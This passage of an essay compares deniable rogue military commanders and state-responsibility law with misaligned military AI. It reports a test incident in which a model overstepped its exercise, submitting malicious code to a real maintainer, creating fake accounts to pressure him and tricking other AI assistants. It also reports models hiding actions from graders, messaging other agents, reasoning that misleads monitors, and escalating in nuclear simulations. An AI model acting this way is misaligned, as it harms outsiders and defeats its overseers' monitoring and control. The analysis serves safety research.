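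NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, avoided the dispute by calling Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and did not invoke Article 5, which covers armed attacks on a member. The alliance then moved more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border. The allies did not have to agree on whether Russia was probing Poland's defences or flying drones carelessly near the border, because these measures made sense in either case.

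### Why a rival plays along

The political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals keep each other's secrets to limit wars. By Winter-Levy's account of the argument, leaders fear that an angry public will force them to retaliate, and that the other side will misread how far they mean to go. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans in Korea, he would have faced demands to strike the Soviet Union. Keeping quiet let him go on fighting the pilots without that pressure. Stalin's effort to hide them suggested that he, too, wanted the fighting to stay in Korea.

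Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. It describes covert fighting as taking place "backstage", where both sides can exceed the limits of a war without an audience that demands escalation. Neither government needs to believe the other's story or make an explicit deal.

The Americans have also used such stories. In Good Authority's *Russia and the U.S. just defused a potential crisis in Syria* (2018), Carson cites American plans to blame an "apparent navigational error" if men died on secret missions in Laos during the Vietnam War. He also describes a deadly 2006 firefight between American and Iranian soldiers on the Iraqi border, which neither government publicized.

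This explains the silence about the Soviet pilots well, but the other cases were hardly secret. Reporters described the soldiers in Crimea as they arrived, and news of the dead at Khasham spread within days. Cormac and Aldrich account for such cases by separating whether an operation is visible from whether the government acknowledges it. British officials made a similar distinction in the 1960s, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it and "deniable" if people would probably suspect Britain but ministers could still deny it in Parliament. President Nasser of Egypt knew so much about Britain's deniable war against his forces in Yemen that he sent the men running it a Christmas card.

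On this view, implausible denials can be useful. The rival learns who is responsible and sees that the government is determined, but is under less pressure to respond because the government has not openly admitted its role. Cormac and Aldrich warn that an aggressor can also exploit the ambiguity, because alliances like NATO decide slowly and some members will welcome a reason to wait.

Critics thought Washington had been too obliging after Khasham. Lake (2018), in *Don't Be Fooled*, wrote that Mattis had handed Putin "plausible deniability" for an attack that went wrong. Hanlon (2018) considered the failure to hold Russia accountable a dangerous precedent. Carson partly agrees. He thinks Putin probably found it easier to send contractors to Syria because he could disown them if they died.

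The critics have a point that officials in Moscow suffered little for the attack. But the attackers lost hundreds of men and captured nothing, and the next group to come too close turned back. Accepting a false story is least dangerous when the attack has already failed. In Crimea, by contrast, doubt about who the soldiers were could only help Russia, because each day without resistance strengthened its control.

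### State responsibility

A government can also deny involvement to avoid legal responsibility. Whether this works depends mainly on whether the attackers belonged to its armed forces. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Courts generally treat the main ones as binding custom, although they are not a treaty.

Article 7 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for its officials and soldiers when they act in that capacity, even if the person "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". A state therefore cannot defend itself by claiming that a general mutinied, even if the claim is true. Under this rule Japan would be responsible for the Kwantung Army and Pakistan for the soldiers at Kargil. The men in Crimea were still Russian soldiers,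 so removing their insignia made no legal difference. Russia would also be responsible for its drones, unless it could show that an irresistible or unforeseen event had made the intrusion impossible to prevent. That would be hard to argue for a state that knowingly sent them through heavy jamming near a border.

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people counts as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Men whom a government sends abroad as "volunteers" are a standard example of people who meet this test, so China could not have escaped responsibility for Peng's army by calling its soldiers volunteers.

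Courts have disagreed about how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. The United States had financed, trained and supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test for organized armed groups. Under this "overall control" test, a state is responsible if it equips or pays the group and helps plan its military activity in general, even if it did not direct the particular act.

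The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007. It found that Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide through the Bosnian Serb forces, but had failed in its duty to prevent it. The court recognized that a group can count as part of a state if it depends completely on that state, but found that the Bosnian Serb leaders had kept some real independence.

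Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1980 to the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran. The court held that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, but became so when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to keep holding the hostages. A government can welcome or profit from an act without adopting it in this legal sense. When soldiers seize territory without orders, their state is responsible whether or not it adopts the seizure.

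Wagner shows how useful a private company can be under these rules. On 27 June 2023, after Prigozhin's brief mutiny, Putin said that the state had fully financed the group, paying it 86.2 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in the year to May 2023 (TASS's *Putin says Wagner group fully financed by Russian government*). Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) considers whether this funding would make Russia responsible for Wagner's conduct. The payments Putin described began in 2022, and Wagner also earned money from other governments and from Prigozhin's businesses. Its rebellion against the military leadership made it hard to describe as a mere instrument of the state.

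Another rule, Article 5, covers companies that a state's own law empowers to do government work. But Russian law bans mercenary companies, which might help Russia escape responsibility under Article 5 for the company it paid. A court applying the effective control test to Khasham would need evidence that Russian officials had directed the attack there. The permission Prigozhin claimed to have from a minister might not be enough.

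## Where the comparison with rogue commanders fails for misaligned military AI

A government that gives weapons to an AI system is delegating to an agent it may not fully understand, and the history of rogue commanders might help. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the comparison in a simulated nuclear crisis where language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorized action, and only the affected side knew. Payne wanted to see whether a model could explain such an event and whether its opponent could tell it from aggression, and cited the Cuban missile crisis as a case where this mattered.

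*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also begins with research on how organizations make unintended errors with nuclear weapons. It is about the advice language models might give officials.

If the comparison holds, a state whose AI attacks a rival without orders can use the remedies that worked for human officers, such as disavowal, punishment and withdrawal. Otherwise, the rival may not know what evidence to ask for.

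### What counts as misalignment

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend.

If a navy sends an AI-controlled patrol boat to watch a strait, with orders not to fire first, and the boat sinks a foreign ship, misalignment is only one possible explanation.

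| Explanation | What happened | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system identified the ship correctly and fired because of an aim it had acquired in training | The officers at Mukden |
| Malfunction | A faulty sensor registered an attack that never took place | Maultsby's navigational error |
| Hacking | An outsider took control of the boat | A thief with the key to a Jupiter missile |
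| Faithful execution of a bad order | A commander had told the boat to sink anything that crossed a line, and forgot to cancel the order | The Atlas test launch that nobody recalled |

The rival government sees the same sunken ship in every case, and it must also consider that the attacking navy may have ordered the attack and be falsely blaming the software.

The evidence discussed here comes from a cybersecurity test that went wrong, later reruns of that test, and crisis simulations. None of it comes from a military AI that defied its own state in a war.

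### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet and turned off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

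*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

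In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" belonging to the exercise. The investigators replayed the attack to find out whether this mistake explained it. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and the internet live. Mythos 5 then continued the task from there, while another program simulated the outside world's responses. The investigators ran each version 25 times.

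With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The ban worked much better than the facts alone. Similarly, MacArthur obeyed a precise order about the Yalu bridges after stretching a vaguer one about the border. But a weapon that attacked despite such a ban 12 percent of the time would be extremely dangerous.

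Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
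| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect limited skill more than restraint. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs the model's reasoning included a statement that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. All of these results come from hacking exercises, and the investigators do not claim they apply to other settings.

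### Motive

The officers in the historical cases mostly wanted gains for their own state. Ishiwara wanted Manchuria for Japan, and Pakistan's generals wanted Kashmir, so their governments were tempted to adopt what they had done. An AI's aims might serve neither side. A system that had learned in training to maximize recorded hits might start a battle that both governments wanted to avoid. Its government would gain nothing by keeping the result, so its denial that it had ordered the attack would be more believable, and the two governments could work together to stop the system.

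The AISI incident looks more like the work of an overzealous officer. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards completing its assigned task, though they admit this is difficult to establish. The model was trying to get the data its testers had asked for, but it used means they had not approved. A military system with the same fault might destroy a radar station its commanders had long wanted gone. Their government would then be as tempted to approve the act afterwards as if an officer had done it.

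The investigators suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish a task. If so, training had an effect like the promotions after Mukden, which rewarded officers for results regardless of how they got them. The evidence is indirect because AISI does not know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

### Numbers

Officers disagree, and sometimes one restrains another, as Arkhipov probably did on B-59. Copies of one model, however, share the same training, so they may all fail in the same situation.

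Suppose a state lets a weapon fire only if three copies of a model agree, and each copy wrongly recommends firing in one situation out of ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one situation out of 1,000. If they always err in the same situations, all three will be wrong in one situation out of ten, and the second and third copies add no protection. The replays of Mythos 5 with 16 additions resemble the second case, since none of the 25 runs abandoned the attack.

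However, copies of a model do not always behave alike. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models many variations of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that introduces randomness and shuffled the answer options each time.

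A safeguard could use this variation by blocking any action on which copies disagree. But a copy that gives a different answer by chance may not have detected a problem, and its disagreement will restrain the others only if engineers have built a mechanism for that. Communication between copies can also increase the risk. iTnews reports that an agent in one of AISI's runs left instructions for agents in other runs.

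Human organizations can fail together too. The Korea Army had agreed in advance to reinforce the Kwantung Army, so it was no check on the plotters. A state could instead combine models from different developers, which behave differently. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 and 23 percent of their answers, respectively. Combining models would not remove every shared weakness, since all the models AISI questioned about the maintainer sometimes used the same bad arguments.

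### Levers

The threat of a court-martial can deter an officer from unauthorized action because he has a career and a reputation to lose. Retraining, replacing or shutting down a model mostly corrects the problem after the model has acted. A government cannot count on the prospect of these measures to deter a model, and a model that did act to avoid shutdown would have a reason to conceal what it had done.

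Disabling a model should be politically easier than punishing a general. Italy took fifteen months to remove D'Annunzio from Fiume, and enormous crowds cheered MacArthur after Truman dismissed him. A defence ministry could withdraw every copy of a model within a day without creating a popular hero, if its forces could manage without it. If they could not, the government would be in a position similar to Sharif's after Kargil, when he left the planners in their posts because he feared the army.

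The government might also be unable to correct the model itself. AISI could change its tests, but it needed Anthropic to change Mythos 5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it was analysing this incident and three of its own. A state that bought its military AI from a private company would similarly depend on that company, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

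Retraining may work well, but a government that retrains a model after an attack cannot yet be sure it has fixed the problem. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs, against 60 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models also recognized much more often that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement.

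### Monitoring

In 1931, ministers in Tokyo had to rely on the army that was disobeying them for their news. By contrast, a state could record every instruction its military AI receives and every action it takes. The history of the telegraph gives some reason for optimism, since unauthorized conquests were less common where the capital could communicate quickly, though they still occurred.

People still have to find the important part of the record. UK AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The institute's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers only on the 28th.

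Anthropic had a similar problem with separate incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Claude was therefore checking the conduct of other versions of itself, which was practical at that scale but would be unlikely to satisfy a suspicious rival.

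A complete log also may not show why a system acted. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of its answers cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fictional world, although it was correct. All 15 bad arguments that the investigators catalogued favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

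Reasoning like this can mislead an overseer who reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring program would probably have missed one of the earlier break-ins by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its conduct look acceptable. A model also doesn't always write down the relevant reasoning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an earlier model once worked out, during training, how to hide its actions from the grading system but left this out of its written notes.

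Officers' motives are also obscure. Historians still argue about why Apis armed the assassins at Sarajevo, even though he left a signed confession. A rival deciding whether an act was authorized mainly needs to know what orders the system had, and an AI's log could show this more clearly than generals' memoirs do. But the state accused of the attack would hold the log.

### Speed

Kennedy had several hours to think after Anderson's U-2 was shot down, partly because the news travelled slowly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) observes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow things down until tempers cool. If AI systems on both sides could fire without human approval, one could respond to the other's mistake before either government knew about it.

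The same study describes an earlier experiment in which five language models managed a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions. All five escalated at first, without any predictable pattern. Deadlines seem to make some models much more aggressive. Payne ran 21 games with three models and scored their actions on a scale where 450 marked tactical nuclear use and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario was played only with a deadline or only without one.

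The random accidents mattered most when a model had already escalated very far. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war because the game's accident rule raised its action to the top of the scale. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

But AI does not have to remove the time for diplomacy. The AISI attack unfolded over days, and it failed partly because a person had to approve the code. A navy could require an officer's consent before its patrol boat fires. Crises without AI can also move too fast, as one nearly did when American pilots armed with nuclear missiles were sent to meet Maultsby. The time available depends on what each state allows its systems to do without human approval, and a state that fears a surprise attack may be tempted to allow more.

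### Proof

A government can publicly dismiss a commander to show that it did not order an attack, and this is persuasive because it loses the commander's services. It loses little by deleting a model if it has kept a copy, and a rival cannot easily check that it hasn't. Withdrawing from service every aircraft or ship that uses the model would be more convincing, because the rival could see this happen and a government that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to weaken its own defences.

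The government could also offer to replay the incident, which it can't do with a general. If the same model attacked again under the same peaceful orders, this would support the claim that no one ordered the first attack. But a failure to repeat the attack would prove little. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If that were its true rate, five faithful reruns would all pass without incident about 31 percent of the time, and ten would about 10 percent of the time.

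A successful replay could also mislead, because a guilty government could alter the record of the model's orders or retrain the model to attack. Both sides could reduce this risk by exchanging digital fingerprints of their models before a crisis, so that each could detect a later substitution. The rival would still need to examine the model and its logs, and might learn from them how to defeat the weapon. In 1962 Strategic Air Command would not even tell its own lost pilot where he was, for fear of exposing an intelligence source.

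AISI and Anthropic had no such conflict, yet they let only a few researchers see the complete transcripts. For the earlier break-ins, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two hostile states could perhaps agree on a neutral investigator, but they would have to do so beforehand.

Proving that a corrected model was safe would be harder still. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that their tests found no confirmed sabotage by four models. That result is reassuring only about the situations the testers thought to include. A human officer's replacement might also disobey, but a rival can at least judge him by his past conduct and by what happened to his predecessor.

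In Payne's simulation, some models treated an accident as something to exploit. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote privately that the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Such a model might advise a government to leave its rival uncertain when the government should be explaining itself.

This evidence is only suggestive. The models in Payne's game played heads of state, so the game did not test whether a military system would obey one. A model's answers also do not establish that it has a fixed character. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

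### Institutions and aims

A sceptic could object that these risks will depend more on human institutions than on any model's aims. The AISI incident lends this view considerable support. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It gave them internet access, removed their safeguards and did not notice the results for days.

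On this view, Mythos 5's conduct was unauthorized but not clearly insubordinate, since no order had ruled it out. Better test design might have prevented the episode, just as someone could have cancelled Maultsby's flight.

Institutions determine how much damage a misaligned model can do, but its training affects how often it will try. Under the same conditions in the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in most runs and Opus 5 in almost none. Mythos 5 also continued in 3 of the 25 replays with an explicit ban, which a human officer would have understood.

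Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments should prevent a model from launching them by itself. But as Jensen and colleagues point out, models may shape the assessments and options given to the people who decide. If a president approved an attack because a model had misdescribed the threat, the attack would be authorized, and the country attacked would be right to hold the president responsible.
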